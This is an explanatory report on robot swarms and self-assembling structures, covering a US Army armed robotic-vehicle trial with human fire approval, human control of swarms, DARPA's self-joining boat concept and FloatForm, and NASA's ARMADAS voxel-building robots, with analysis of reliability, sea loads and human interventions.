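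The trial began with a simulated warning from satellite images. To assign the mission, the operator did little more than mark a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles found their own way using their sensors. Halfway up a hill, the leading vehicle detected a possible target and stopped to await orders. Two others moved up to cover it. After the operator approved the shot, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. Three of the vehicles each carried a drone in a closed box, and the Army said the drones could scout or attack.

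The vehicles drove, detected and tracked by themselves, while people chose the mission and the area and decided whether to attack. The operator received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser to DARPA, said that the robots do not pull the trigger until a human tells them to. OKDIARIO's account does not make clear whether the operator or the vehicles themselves decided that two vehicles should move up in support, the detail that would best show how far the group organised itself. It also gives no figures for missed or false detections, which matter a great deal because an operator who sees only a cropped image can easily miss a civilian standing just outside it.

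US European Command had asked for the trial because it wants to send robots ahead of its front line. The planners scheduled another test, with soldiers, for December.

### What human control of a group can mean

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes command, control and coordination, which people tend to lump together as "control". Command refers to the orders people give. Control, in the report's narrower sense, is how those orders become tasks for particular robots, whether through one central robot, several squad leaders or the whole group. Coordination is how the robots carry out the tasks together, for example by following a leader or by voting. Only command involves a person directly once the mission has started, although people design the other two.

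The strictest form of human control is control over each individual robot. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider this impossible for a swarm, and also counterproductive because it would give up the swarm's benefits. The Fort Knox vehicles needed individual human approval only to fire, which is manageable with four vehicles. If 100 robots each sent the operator one image a minute, the operator would have 0.6 seconds to judge each image, too little time for approval to be more than a formality.

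In OFFSET, the commander controlled the task. The commander knew that five drones would search a certain building, but often not which five or exactly what they would meet. This hardly matters for a search, but it matters a lot for an attack, because somebody or something has to identify the target. OFFSET made identification easy with printed tags, and many robots responded to a tag automatically. Adams and colleagues point out that real sensors could produce false identifications, which might increase the commander's workload.

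A person can also limit where and for how long a group operates. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, a 2020 paper on a method tested at FX-3, describes a user marking regions of interest on a tablet. The robots then divided the coverage among themselves by exchanging messages, without constant supervision. Northrop Grumman's operator similarly drew zones that robots had to avoid. A boundary stored on board still applies after the radio link fails, provided the robot knows its own position. But knowing the boundary reveals little about what the robots will do inside it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out how rules for individual robots produce group behaviour.

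For an armed robot group, a combination of these controls is more convincing than any one alone. Limiting where and for how long the robots operate can contain mistakes, and a person can still approve each attack if the group is small enough. How much human control the law should require is a matter for the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

### Do numbers beat defences?

The military argument for large groups is that the defender will run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of robots. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm that overwhelms the launchers at a missile site. Redundancy also helps the attacker. If ten robots each have an independent 30% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million.

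That calculation holds only if the robots fail independently, because spare robots are of little use against a cause that affects all of them. At Fort Campbell the worst failures were shared. A network fault stopped every Raytheon vehicle that depended on the network, and wind brought down drones of the same model one after another. An enemy who jams the group's radio frequencies or slips a false member into the group would be aiming for a shared failure too.

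Northrop Grumman's network avoided one of these weaknesses because its robots relayed messages for one another, so they did not all need contact with a central station. Relaying helps when a building is in the way or a few robots are missing, but a strong enough jammer could still block communication across the whole area. Letting robots continue without a link is more reliable, and it is sensible for surveillance. But an armed robot that can't reach its operator must either hold its fire, which makes jamming an effective defence, or attack without approval. Jamming will therefore push armies towards giving up the human control that DARPA emphasised at Fort Knox.

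Low prices make large groups of drones more affordable, but the advantage is smaller than the prices suggest. Raytheon's vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and at the prices Brown and Adams list, all 183 come to roughly $450,000. The cheap vehicles could not sense and avoid each other quickly enough, so they needed more space and launched more slowly, which made it harder for them to arrive all at once. The team also had to manage hundreds of batteries. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which a group's performance rose with its size, levelled off, and then declined as the robots obstructed one another.

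Numbers are thus most useful against a defence that destroys robots one at a time. OFFSET supports this only weakly even in that case, because its simulated defences stopped large parts of the group early. However, those defences were deliberately dense, and the robots were small commercial models that no army would choose for an assault. The experiments fit better with peaceful uses that Adams and colleagues suggest, such as inspecting infrastructure or spotting wildfires, where nobody is trying to stop the robots and losing a drone only costs money. The perimeter tactic from Fort Benning could protect a damaged power station, but an authoritarian government could also use it to seal off a neighbourhood.

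### How close coordinated groups are to combat

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that robot swarms were not yet operational and called the technology "rather brittle". DARPA was more optimistic at the end of OFFSET, describing the capabilities as "rapidly nearing availability". Nearly five years later, in August 2026, the Army Research Laboratory still presented swarm robotics as research, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. The laboratory expected to pass some of its autonomy projects to universities and other government bodies for further work before soldiers could use them.

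Individual autonomous vehicles are further along than coordinated groups. The American company Forterra says it has completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers (Military Times, *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*, 2026). In an exercise at Fort Bragg in August 2026, the company's mine-clearing truck drove itself while an automated turret on board shot down attacking drones. Neither example involved a group dividing work among its members. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is strong evidence that cheap drones are effective in large quantities, but there is much less public evidence about coordinated groups in combat.

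On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to the same report. Hegseth argued that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that can adapt quickly, more than the merits of any one type of drone (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan writes that the command is to have its own staff, budget, purchasing powers and military career paths, and to support the existing regional commands. Ryan also quotes the head of Ukraine's drone forces, who warned that a new capability can appear before the military has finished buying the previous one.

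The command is still only a plan, called Project Agincourt, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress, and that the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its annual defence bill, with more limited powers to buy equipment.

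On 1 October, without waiting for the command, the Army's acting secretary ordered the creation of autonomous units across several branches, including armour, aviation and engineers, and faster delivery, by fiscal 2028, of autonomous weapons, reconnaissance systems and obstacle-breaching machines.

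## Robot boats that join into bridges and platforms

Unlike the robots in OFFSET, which cooperated but stayed physically separate, robotic boats can fasten themselves together into a structure that carries a load. Two university teams have demonstrated this in pools. The University of Pennsylvania built scale models for DARPA in the early 2010s, and MIT introduced a smaller system called FloatForm in 2025. The largest structure either team reports completing without people handling the boats had eight units. Neither system has worked on open water.

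### DARPA's plan for floating bases made of containers

In 2010 DARPA proposed building bases at sea from boats the size of a standard 20-foot shipping container. Each boat would have its own propulsion, a connector and enough autonomy to join the others in the water. The Register's *US Navy plans self-building floating fortresses* (2010) quotes DARPA's example of ten modules forming a helicopter pad 40 feet (12 m) on each side, with 170 tons of buoyancy. The idea became part of the Tactically Expandable Maritime Platform (TEMP), a programme to turn ordinary container ships into floating supply bases.

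The container shape is attractive because ports, cranes and ships worldwide already handle it. Paulos, Eckenstein and colleagues estimate in *Automated Self-Assembly of Large Maritime Structures by a Team of Robotic Boats* that one large container ship could deliver 14,500 modules. Together they would cover about 215,000 square metres, nearly ten times the footprint of a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier.

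Earlier designers wanted to build floating bases from a few enormous pieces. One version of the Mobile Offshore Base, a 1990s concept for a floating airstrip, had five sections, each 280 m long. Studies found such bases less cost-effective than conventional ships. Small modules would be easier to make and transport, but thousands of them have to be connected, so Paulos and colleagues regard autonomous assembly as a prerequisite.

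The Pennsylvania team built boats at one-twelfth scale, each half a metre long and weighing 7.3 kg. Fully equipped boats had a thruster in each corner, so they could move sideways and turn on the spot as well as go forwards. *Self-Assembly of a Swarm of Autonomous Boats into Floating Structures* (O'Hara, Paulos and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team built more than 60 boats, but that many lacked some of the equipment, including thrusters.

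### How the Pennsylvania boats dock

Boats on water rarely hold still enough for a precise plug and socket, so the connector has a long reach. Each boat has hooks on one long side that sweep out horizontally, and loops of cable on the other that spring-loaded arms hold away from the hull. When a hook catches a loop, a winch reels in the cable and pulls the boats together. General Dynamics and QinetiQ North America, two defence contractors, devised this connector for a full-size container prototype.

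Boats can connect only along their long sides, so they form a pattern like a brick wall in which one boat may touch two neighbours in the next row. Connecting to both at once would be difficult, so a spring in the hook lets a boat connect to one and then the other, even when the hulls are already touching.

A docking attempt has four stages:

1. The boat moves to a standoff point, where it lines up with its place in the structure.
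2. It steadies itself there, and both boats extend their hooks or loops.
3. It drives in, and both boats close their connectors.
4. The central computer compares the boats' relative position with the position they should have if docking has worked.

If the positions don't match, the boat backs off and tries again from a slightly different point, spiralling outwards with each attempt. In a typical failure, the boats are too close and the hook hits the other hull, pushing it away. Changing the angle of approach makes sense because the best angle varies with the water and with camera errors. O'Hara and colleagues admit that their demonstrations often needed these retries and that docking was less efficient than they wanted.

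### Which place to fill first

A person gives the Pennsylvania system a blueprint of the finished structure. Software then has to find an order of assembly in which no boat blocks a place that another boat still has to reach. Finding such an order is extremely hard for parts of any shape, but easy when the parts are identical rectangles in a brick pattern.

The planner starts with one place, called the seed, and draws a graph with an arrow from each place to any place that must wait for it. The arrows never form a loop, so the boats can always make progress. Paulos and colleagues illustrate this with a six-boat island whose places have the numbers 0 to 5. With place 3 as the seed, the boats can fill the island in four rounds:

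| Round | Places filled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | 1 |

If boats filled places 0, 1 and 3 first, place 4 would become a slot between the boats at 3 and 1, and the next boat would have to reach it through a narrow corridor. The graph prevents this by requiring place 4 to be filled before place 1.

The rounds describe only the fastest schedule, and a boat doesn't have to wait for everyone in the previous round. For example, no other place depends on place 2, so if the boat heading there keeps missing its hook, the others can still complete the rest of the island. Using place 1 as the seed would take five rounds instead of four, because the longest chain of places that depend on one another would be longer.

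Planning is fast even for large structures. An ordinary computer of the time took 0.61 seconds on average to plan a structure with 10,000 places from a given seed. Trying every seed to find the best one takes longer, and the computation grows with the square of the number of places.

### Which boat goes where

The assembly plan specifies which places are open. Because the boats are identical, the computer can choose which boat fills each place. It calculates the shortest route from every free boat to every open place, then uses a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm to assign the boats so that the longest single trip is as short as possible. Finally, it times the trips so that the boats don't collide.

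Minimising the longest trip is different from minimising the total distance. Suppose two boats are 0 and 1 metres along a line, and the open places are at 1 and 2 metres. The first boat could travel 2 metres while the second stays put, or each could move 1 metre. The total is 2 metres either way, but the computer will have each boat move 1 metre because that makes the longest trip shorter. The job finishes sooner, and no boat drains its battery much faster than the rest.

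The computation needed to assign boats to places in the structure grows with the cube of the number of boats. Assigning ten boats took less than a second. Assigning 14,500 at once would take about three billion times as much computation, but the system never has to do this because only some places are open at any moment.

All this planning took place on one computer beside the pool. The boats could not detect one another. Four overhead cameras tracked a printed tag on each boat, giving its position to within about 2 cm, 20 to 30 times a second, and the boats followed routes they received over WiFi. Once it had a blueprint, the system as a whole directed itself, but each boat only carried out instructions. This arrangement could let one operator run dozens of boats from a console, but an intruder who took over the console could control them all.

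### What the boats did in the pool

The team first had up to ten boats cross the pool together while avoiding each other and a virtual obstacle. The boats succeeded, but they swerved noticeably when passing from one camera's view to the next because the cameras were slightly misaligned.

Six boats then assembled themselves into the island from the planning example. A person landed a large remote-controlled quadcopter on it and flew it off again. The boats held their position under the downdraught from the rotors, even though the aircraft sometimes hid their tags from the cameras.

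The team built a bridge of 33 boats across a corner of the pool, measuring 3.7 by 2.6 metres, and a toy car drove from one end to the other. The team did not have 33 self-propelled boats, so it reused the ones it had. Up to six at a time joined the bridge, and then people paused the experiment, replaced them with boats without thrusters, and returned the self-propelled boats to the water to build the next part. The experimenters had also set the two ramps exactly the right distance apart for the planned bridge, because the last boat had to connect at both ends at once.

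The bridge is good evidence that the connectors can hold a larger structure together, but weaker evidence for large-scale self-assembly, because the boats never had to assemble in groups of more than six without help. Paulos and colleagues don't report how long the structures took to build or what share of docking attempts succeeded, so nobody can use the experiments to estimate how long a full-size base would take.

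### FloatForm: boats that do more of their own planning

FloatForm reduces the dependence on a central computer. Wang, Hagemann and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reconfiguring Modular Robotic Boats*, describe eight square boats, each 21 cm across, in a 4 by 2.7 metre tank. Each boat has magnets behind its four sides and a single motor that pushes them all out against the hull to attract neighbours, or pulls them in to let go. The magnets can draw in another boat from 10 to 12 cm away and use no power while holding it.

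The boats all run the same program. After receiving a target shape, which is deliberately too large at first, each boat calculates its own velocity from an imaginary force:

F = k₁Fₐ + k₂Fᵣ

Fₐ pulls the boat towards the shape, and Fᵣ pushes it away from nearby boats and nudges the group towards a square grid. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the balance between the two. As the boats gather, the shape shrinks, which brings them closer together without blocking one another.

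This method produces roughly the right shape but can't guarantee a perfect grid. A central planner therefore makes a single assignment of exact positions to the boats. It uses the same Hungarian algorithm as the Pennsylvania system, but here the algorithm minimises the total distance. The boats then steer themselves into place and switch on their magnets. The assembled group can travel as one vessel, with each boat calculating its own share of the movement.

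Each run took four to eight minutes. Groups of four boats completed nine of ten trials without human help, and groups of eight completed seven. The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. MIT's announcement, *Tiny robot boats build floating structures* (Gordon, 2026), repeats these results and adds that the method also worked in simulations of up to 64 boats.

| | Pennsylvania boats | FloatForm |
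|---|---|---|
| Size of boat | 50 cm long | 21 cm square |
| Connector | Hook and cable loop, on the long sides | Magnets on all four sides |
| Planning | Central computer | Mostly on each boat, with a central planner for final positions |
| Positioning | Overhead cameras | Fixed ultrasonic beacons and onboard motion sensors |
| Most boats assembled without handling | 6 | 8 |
| Reported success | No rate given; retries often necessary | 90% with four boats, 70% with eight |

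Like FloatForm, the Pennsylvania planner was designed to let several boats dock at once, although Wang and colleagues write that earlier systems on water lacked parallel assembly. The two systems differ in that every FloatForm boat moves from the start, whereas a Pennsylvania boat waits until a place is open for it.

"Self-reconfiguration", FloatForm's term for changing shape, is also an overstatement. The boats let go of each other, spread out and assemble again from scratch. Because one motor works all four sides, a boat can't release one neighbour while still holding another. A FloatForm bridge therefore couldn't change shape with people standing on it.

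### Why reliability has to rise with size

FloatForm's 70% success rate is respectable for eight prototypes, but the same reliability per boat would be far too low for a much larger group. If a structure is complete only when all n boats succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. For FloatForm's eight boats, p is about 95.6%, because 0.956⁸ is about 0.7. At that rate, a group of 33 boats, the size of the Pennsylvania bridge, would succeed 23% of the time, and a group of 1,000 would practically never succeed.

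For a 90% chance of completing a structure of 1,000 boats, the required reliability p is 0.9^(1/1,000), or about 99.99%. That allows one failure in roughly 9,500 boats. For DARPA's 14,500 modules, the same chance allows one failure in about 138,000.

Retries would greatly improve the odds of completion if each attempt were independent. With a 95.6% chance of success per attempt, a boat would fail three times in a row only about once in 12,000 times, and the structure of 1,000 boats would have a 92% chance of completion. A fourth attempt would give 14,500 boats a 95% chance. But the attempts are not fully independent, because a boat with a broken thruster will fail every time, and shared faults like those at Fort Campbell will stop many boats at once.

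FloatForm's 70% success rate already includes some retries. Boats sometimes collide while latching, or get stuck short of their places where the attraction and repulsion cancel out. They then shake themselves free and try again. Shaking presumably did not fix the problem in the three failed runs, so more retries would help less than the formula implies.

A better remedy is to replace the broken boat. Any working boat can take its place, provided something can move it out of the way. The designers could also accept a few gaps, although a gap matters much more in a narrow bridge than in the middle of a wide platform. Robots that build with loose blocks face a similar problem with misplaced parts.

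Ten trials are too few to predict much about groups of more than eight boats. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the difference between four and eight boats could be chance. In the MIT announcement, Wang claims that assembly time need not rise much with the number of boats. This is plausible for the steering calculations, since each boat's calculation includes only its neighbours, but the central assignment still covers every boat, and real boats also get in each other's way.

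### What waves do to the joints

Waves are a harder obstacle than planning. Paulos and colleagues calculated the loads in sea state three, a moderate sea with waves about 1.25 m high and 88 m from crest to crest. About 14 container modules, placed end to end, would fit between two crests. If the deck stays perfectly flat, the crests hold it up while the modules over the trough have too little water beneath them, so the joints have to carry their weight.

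The resulting sideways force on a joint, called shear, could reach 300 kilonewtons, about the weight of 30 tonnes. The bending load would be 900 kilonewton-metres, like hanging more than 90 tonnes from the end of a one-metre arm. Paulos and colleagues expect forces of this size to break up standard shipping containers.

A deck that bends with the water avoids most of that load. In a regular swell of those dimensions, neighbouring modules would tilt only about one degree relative to each other, based on simple geometry. Short waves bend the deck more, because one module may be rising while the next is falling. In a simulation of four loosely connected model boats, neighbours tilted by up to 8.4 degrees relative to each other in waves less than two boat lengths long. Observers of the same test in the pool estimated 6 degrees by eye.

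Vehicles and aircraft need a flatter surface, and the toy car's wheels got stuck when gaps opened between boats. The Pennsylvania design therefore lets an operator adjust the joints. Tightening the winches squeezes padding between the hulls and stiffens the deck, and loosening them lets it flex. The team changed the stiffness of a 20-boat structure in less than a second, and the stiffer version moved noticeably less in small waves. At sea, the operator would have to decide when to stiffen the deck for use and when to loosen it so that it survives, and these needs will conflict in bad weather.

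The pool tests also make the joints look stronger than they would be at full size. If a boat and the waves around it both become 12 times larger in every dimension, the forces grow with volume, by a factor of 1,728, but the cross-section of each joint grows by a factor of only 144. The stress on the joints is therefore 12 times greater. The pool waves were gentle even for a model, equivalent to waves about half a metre high at full size.

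FloatForm is further from practical use, because its team has demonstrated the boats moving as a single structure only in calm water. Alejandro Gonzalez-Garcia, one of its designers, told Gordon that boats this small "cannot work" in very rough water. Larger boats would cope better, but their latches would have to carry heavier loads, so the team suggests replacing the magnets with mechanical locks.

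### Finding a neighbour without beacons or cameras overhead

Both teams tracked every boat with equipment installed around the pool. FloatForm uses four ultrasonic beacons fixed above the corners of its tank. The time the sound takes to arrive gives a boat's distance from each beacon, and two receivers on the boat show which way it is facing. The system is accurate to about 2 cm, according to Wang and colleagues' supplementary information, but echoes and neighbouring boats add errors that can leave the finished shape imperfect.

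Disaster zones and enemy coasts won't have such beacons. Ordinary GPS can bring boats to the right area, but it isn't accurate enough for docking. OFFSET's robots had position errors of up to 5 metres, nearly the length of a container. Paulos and colleagues propose differential GPS, which uses a reference station to correct errors. Their cameras were accurate to 2 cm, which corresponds to 24 cm at full size, and they consider differential GPS roughly accurate enough. It would still require a reference station, and jamming could disable it.

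A boat that is about to dock needs to know where its neighbour is, rather than its own position on a map. MIT's earlier Roboat project, which develops larger autonomous boats for Amsterdam's canals, took this approach. According to Engadget (2019), its boats used cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to find printed tags on other boats. A ball on one boat then entered a funnel-shaped socket on another, a laser confirmed its arrival, and the boat tried again if it missed. MIT News describes the same boats disconnecting and reassembling into different shapes.

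At sea, the boats would most practically use satellite navigation for the journey and direct sensing for the last few metres. Spray, darkness and waves that hide a tag would make direct sensing harder than in a canal. FloatForm's coordination method should tolerate a change of sensors fairly well. The team made each boat ignore messages from more than half a metre away so that the method would also work with cameras or infrared sensors that detect only close neighbours.

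### Military bases and disaster relief

Boats that join into a platform could give a military a base where it has no friendly port or airfield. The Register cites a precedent from the 1980s, when American special forces in the Persian Gulf used two converted oil-industry barges as bases for helicopters and gunboats against Iranian minelaying. DARPA did not mention that operation, but the journalist thought its plan was clearly aimed at a modern version. The Pennsylvania laboratory's project page, ModLab's *Tactically Expandable Maritime Platform (T.E.M.P.)*, is more explicit about military uses and describes possible modules for fuel, living quarters, ammunition or gun batteries.

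A base made of thousands of compartments would be hard to sink with one hit, and spare modules could replace damaged ones. It would also be large, slow and easy to find, and an attacker could aim at the joints or at anything stored on top. Cheap long-range drones have made these weaknesses more serious since 2010. The concept is more convincing for uses such as temporary piers and river crossings in sheltered water behind the front, where assembly without a crew could keep engineers out of danger.

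The boats would face similar limits in disaster relief. O'Hara and colleagues suggest using them as offshore bases for islands after a hurricane, and a floating pier could help when the harbour is wrecked. But their design is meant for moderate seas, so rough water after the storm might delay assembly for days. The platform must then stay in place for weeks. A FloatForm battery lasts up to three hours, and the Pennsylvania boats held their position with thrusters, so a relief platform would need anchors or much more energy.

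The same boats could close a harbour mouth or a river to civilian traffic. A platform that broke up in a storm would also be an accidental hazard, scattering heavy steel boxes across shipping lanes.

Canals and city rivers are the most likely first setting because they are calm and a city could install positioning equipment along the banks. The FloatForm team proposes markets, stages, and temporary bridges to relieve traffic in an emergency. These structures need tens of boats rather than thousands, which makes the reliability problem much easier.

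### What became of the DARPA programme

DARPA completed TEMP's first phase in 2012, according to a June report in Marine Technology News, *Containerships Figure in Disaster Relief Plan* (2012). The phase produced designs for four systems, none of them self-joining boats. DARPA's *TEMP* lists living and power units for a container ship, cranes that compensate for the ship's motion, amphibious vehicles with air-filled floats on their tracks, and an uncrewed aircraft that hangs from a parachute-like wing. With these, a ship could anchor offshore and send supplies straight to the beach without a floating platform in between.

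DARPA cancelled plans to demonstrate the complete system because of cost. It considered developing the amphibious vehicle and the aircraft further, then closed the programme. O'Hara and colleagues had said the next step for the boats was to experiment with several full-size containers, but the programme's final list of technologies does not show that DARPA did so.

The boats' high price probably counted against them, because every module has to be a complete robot. Even at an assumed $20,000 each, 14,500 modules would cost $290 million, not including anything placed on top. Plain barges are cheaper, but they need tugboats to move them and crews to connect them.

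The US Navy is still looking for better ways to build on water. In August 2025, one of its engineering centres spent a week assembling, operating and dismantling a ten-section barge at Port Hueneme, California, as part of a project on repairing damaged ports (Linares, 2025, *NAVFAC EXWC Tests, Evaluates Modular Barge System for Warfighter Needs*). A robotic version would need an engine and a computer in each section, and with only ten sections to connect, it would have to save a lot of labour to justify adding them.

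## Robots that build and repair structures: NASA's ARMADAS and barrier-building machines

ARMADAS is a NASA system in which small robots build a structure by walking over it and bolting on lightweight blocks. The blocks have no motors or electronics, so a few robots can assemble hundreds of them. In DARPA's floating base, by contrast, each boat had to be a complete robot. In a laboratory test, three ARMADAS robots built a shed-sized shelter from 256 blocks, but people loaded the blocks and had to attend to the robots by hand about twice an hour. ARMADAS also can't yet anchor its structures in the ground. Romu, a Harvard robot, addresses anchoring by driving steel sheets into soil.

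NASA's project page, *Automated Reconfigurable Mission Adaptive Digital Assembly Systems* (ARMADAS), dates the project to October 2017 and lists habitats, large antennas and a spaceport among the things the system might build. NASA wants robots to put up such structures before astronauts arrive. Gregg, Catanoso and colleagues (2024) give the main account of the technology in *Ultra-light, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials*. They call the system "self-reprogrammable" because they count the robots and the blocks as a single machine. But the blocks can't move by themselves, so this is external assembly rather than self-assembly.

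### The blocks and the three robots

The blocks, called voxels, are open frames about 30 cm across. Each has six square faces that meet at their corners and are moulded from plastic reinforced with chopped carbon fibre. A voxel weighs 291 g, and its faces cost $7.43 each at prototype quantities, or about $45 for all six. The faces contain the fasteners that join one voxel to the next.

Adding a voxel takes four steps:

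1. A person loads the voxel onto the cargo robot at the supply point.
2. The cargo robot carries it across the outside of the structure. It moves like an inchworm, holding on with one foot while the other reaches for the next voxel.
3. The crane robot takes the voxel and sets it in place, using one of its own feet as a hand.
4. The fastening robot, which climbs through the inside of the lattice, grips the new voxel and its neighbour, pulls them into line and turns the four fasteners between them.

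The cargo and crane robots are the same model, except that the cargo robot has an extra gripper for its load. They weigh just under 5 kg each, and the fastening robot weighs less than 4 kg.

### How the robots work without cameras

Guides on the robots and voxels correct errors in stages, so each stage only has to leave the voxel within reach of the next. The robots have to place a new voxel within 1.78 cm of its proper position and within 3 degrees of the right angle. As the fastening robot pushes through the face, ski-shaped guides reduce the sideways error to less than 0.1 mm. Its claws then close a gap of up to 1.34 cm between the two voxels, and the fasteners can accommodate a final misalignment of 2 mm.

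The robots use the same principle to track their position. A wheeled robot that estimates its position by measuring its own movement gradually loses accuracy because small errors add up. An ARMADAS robot counts whole steps, and the guides on its feet centre it on a voxel at the end of each one, so an error in one step doesn't carry over to the next. In the test, the cargo robot walked more than 3 km without a camera or any outside positioning system.

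Other modular robots still depend on such equipment. In *An Agnostic End-Effector Alignment Controller for Robust Assembly of Modular Space Robots* (Karimov, Neppel and colleagues, 2025), a robotic limb lined itself up with a wheel module in a sand-filled test area at Japan's space agency. Sixteen motion-capture cameras tracked both parts, and an operator started each stage. The average remaining error was 4.5 to 8.8 mm, depending on the limb and the software. The Pennsylvania boats and FloatForm also relied on cameras or beacons around the pool.

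ARMADAS robots avoid the problem by staying on the lattice they build. They can do very little anywhere else, and people had to put down a "seed" of five voxels before the robots could start. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes MIT robots that also depend on their lattice, since they walk on it as they build.

### The 256-voxel test

The team chose a shelter because its roof would show that the robots could build overhangs. The build took 100.4 hours (4.2 days) of running time, excluding all pauses, or about 24 minutes per voxel. The researchers switched the robots off each evening, and NASA says the team spread the work over several weeks so that they could watch it during office hours.

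Gregg and colleagues calculate that the robots built at 20,000 cubic millimetres per second, faster than typical 3D printers. This figure counts the whole volume of each voxel, which is nearly all air. The finished shelter contained about 75 kg of material, so the robots placed roughly three quarters of a kilogram an hour. Voxels that travelled further from the supply point took longer to place. Adding supply points or cargo robots would speed up the work.

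According to the paper, people prepared the plan for this build, including the order of the voxels and the robots' routes, and checked it for collisions in a simulator, although NASA credits software with planning the robots' tasks in its announcement. During the run, a central computer sent simple wireless commands such as "step up", and each robot carried them out using movements stored on board. The build was therefore scripted rather than self-directed, although the robots could detect their own faults and retry some failed movements.

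The team has also written software that could take over part of the planning. A person supplies the positions of the voxels and the order in which to place them, which the Pennsylvania boats' planner could work out itself. The software treats each pose a robot can adopt on the structure as a point on a map, and links two points if the robot can move from one to the other in a single step. It plans the robots' routes one after another and reserves each point for the time when a robot will be there. Every robot also has a parking place and must always have a clear path to it, so the robots can't trap one another. In a simulation that left out the fastening robots, three teams of robots built a tower this way.

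### How often people had to step in

When a robot detected a fault that it could not clear, the system paused and alerted an operator. Sometimes the operator could fix the problem remotely, usually by telling the robot to try again. In other cases somebody had to go over and handle the robot, which Gregg and colleagues call a "touch recovery". They give these figures for mechanical faults:

| Robot and task | Operations | Mechanical faults | Hands-on recoveries |
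|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo robot | 14,185 | 218 | 118 |
| Crane robot | 478 | 10 | 7 |
| Fastening robot, moving | 711 | 46 | 30 |
| Fastening robot, bolting | 596 | 33 | 7 |
| Total | | 307 | 162 |

The test ran for 6,023 minutes, so 162 hands-on recoveries work out at one about every 37 minutes.

The total excludes another 30 hands-on recoveries, 12 from snagged power cables and 18 from electronic faults such as lost communication. Gregg and colleagues left them out because a working system would run on batteries and communicate differently. That is fair for the cables but less convincing for communication, since electronics and radio links are unlikely to work better on a construction site than in a laboratory. With all 192 recoveries included, somebody had to handle a robot every 31 minutes on average.

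Routine help took even more of people's time. Workers loaded the voxels one by one, and if 256 loadings are added to the 192 recoveries, the robots needed human help about every 13 minutes. The fastening robot also needed fresh batteries about every three hours, and a spare replaced it during maintenance.

*Robotic Infrastructure Construction and Maintenance Systems* (Ritter, Bokhari and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the outside intervention as "extremely limited", with a success rate above 95%. That rate is correct for single operations. The cargo robot completed 99.2% of its movements without hands-on help, but it made about 55 movements for every voxel. By the same arithmetic as for FloatForm's boats, the chance of completing all 55 without such help is about 64%.

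This matters most for large structures such as bridges, which Ritter and colleagues expect to need hundreds of thousands of parts. At the rates in the test, one team of robots would need about four and a half years of running time to place 100,000 voxels, with some 63,000 hands-on recoveries for mechanical faults alone. Ten teams could finish in a tenth of the time but would need the same number of recoveries, so people would have to intervene ten times as often.

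Better parts should prevent many of the faults. A support strut cracked from fatigue, and worn drive belts skipped. Gregg and colleagues say later versions of the robots correct both problems. Eliminating the 53 belt skips alone would have reduced the hands-on recoveries for mechanical faults to 109, or one every 55 minutes. The team also argues that the robots are cheap enough for spares to take over from broken ones. On the Moon, another robot would have to remove any broken one that blocked the way.

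### Why the structure is strong

Self-assembling modules usually carry their own connectors. Magnets are simple but weak, while motorised latches hold better but add weight the finished structure doesn't need. In ARMADAS the motors stay in the robots, so the voxels need only a light mechanical fastener that a robot can tighten from outside the joint.

One fastener withstands a pull of 797 newtons, about the weight of 81 kg. Gregg and colleagues estimate that the magnets in an earlier lattice of similar shape could hold about 55 newtons, less than a tenth as much. The robots add little weight because there are only three of them. Including their mass raises the shelter's density from 10.3 to 12.1 kg per cubic metre.

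To measure strength, the team crushed three cubes, each made of 27 voxels and nearly a metre across. Each cube weighed less than 8 kg, and the average breaking load was 9,513 newtons, about the weight of 970 kg, according to the supplementary tables by Gregg and colleagues. People had assembled the cubes by hand, so the test measured the strength of the design rather than the quality of the robots' assembly. The fasteners broke before the struts buckled, which suggests that stronger joints would make the whole lattice stronger.

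NASA compares the lattice's strength and stiffness for its weight to those of long bridges and aircraft wings, but the cubes failed at a pressure of about 11 kilopascals. That is the pressure at the foot of a wall holding back water a little over a metre deep. Engineers can make a lattice stronger by using thicker struts or better materials, but this adds weight. Ritter and colleagues still describe the voxel's structural ability as unconfirmed, and are working on computer models and further load tests that could eventually support its certification as a building product.

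### Taking a structure apart and repairing it

The robots can also remove and reuse voxels. In a separate demonstration, the fastening robot unbolted a voxel, a transport robot moved it to a new position, and the fastening robot bolted it on again. If the robots count as part of the machine, this is self-reconfiguration. Robots at a lunar base could use this ability to turn an old tower into a shelter without new material from Earth.

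Repair would use the same movements as assembly. Earlier research found that replacing a lattice's broken cells restores its performance, and the ARMADAS robots have handled damaged voxels and walked over broken struts in development tests. However, the robots cannot yet find damage themselves. Gregg and colleagues say that full repair would require extra sensors on the robots or the voxels, and NASA plans to add inspection tools.

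Reversible fasteners create a risk that welded joints don't. An intruder who could send commands through the central computer could order the robots to unbolt part of a structure that people were using. A sensible safeguard would be a physical lock on load-bearing joints, or a rule stored on the fastening robot that stops it from opening them without separate approval, though either would slow legitimate repairs.

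### The project in 2025 and 2026

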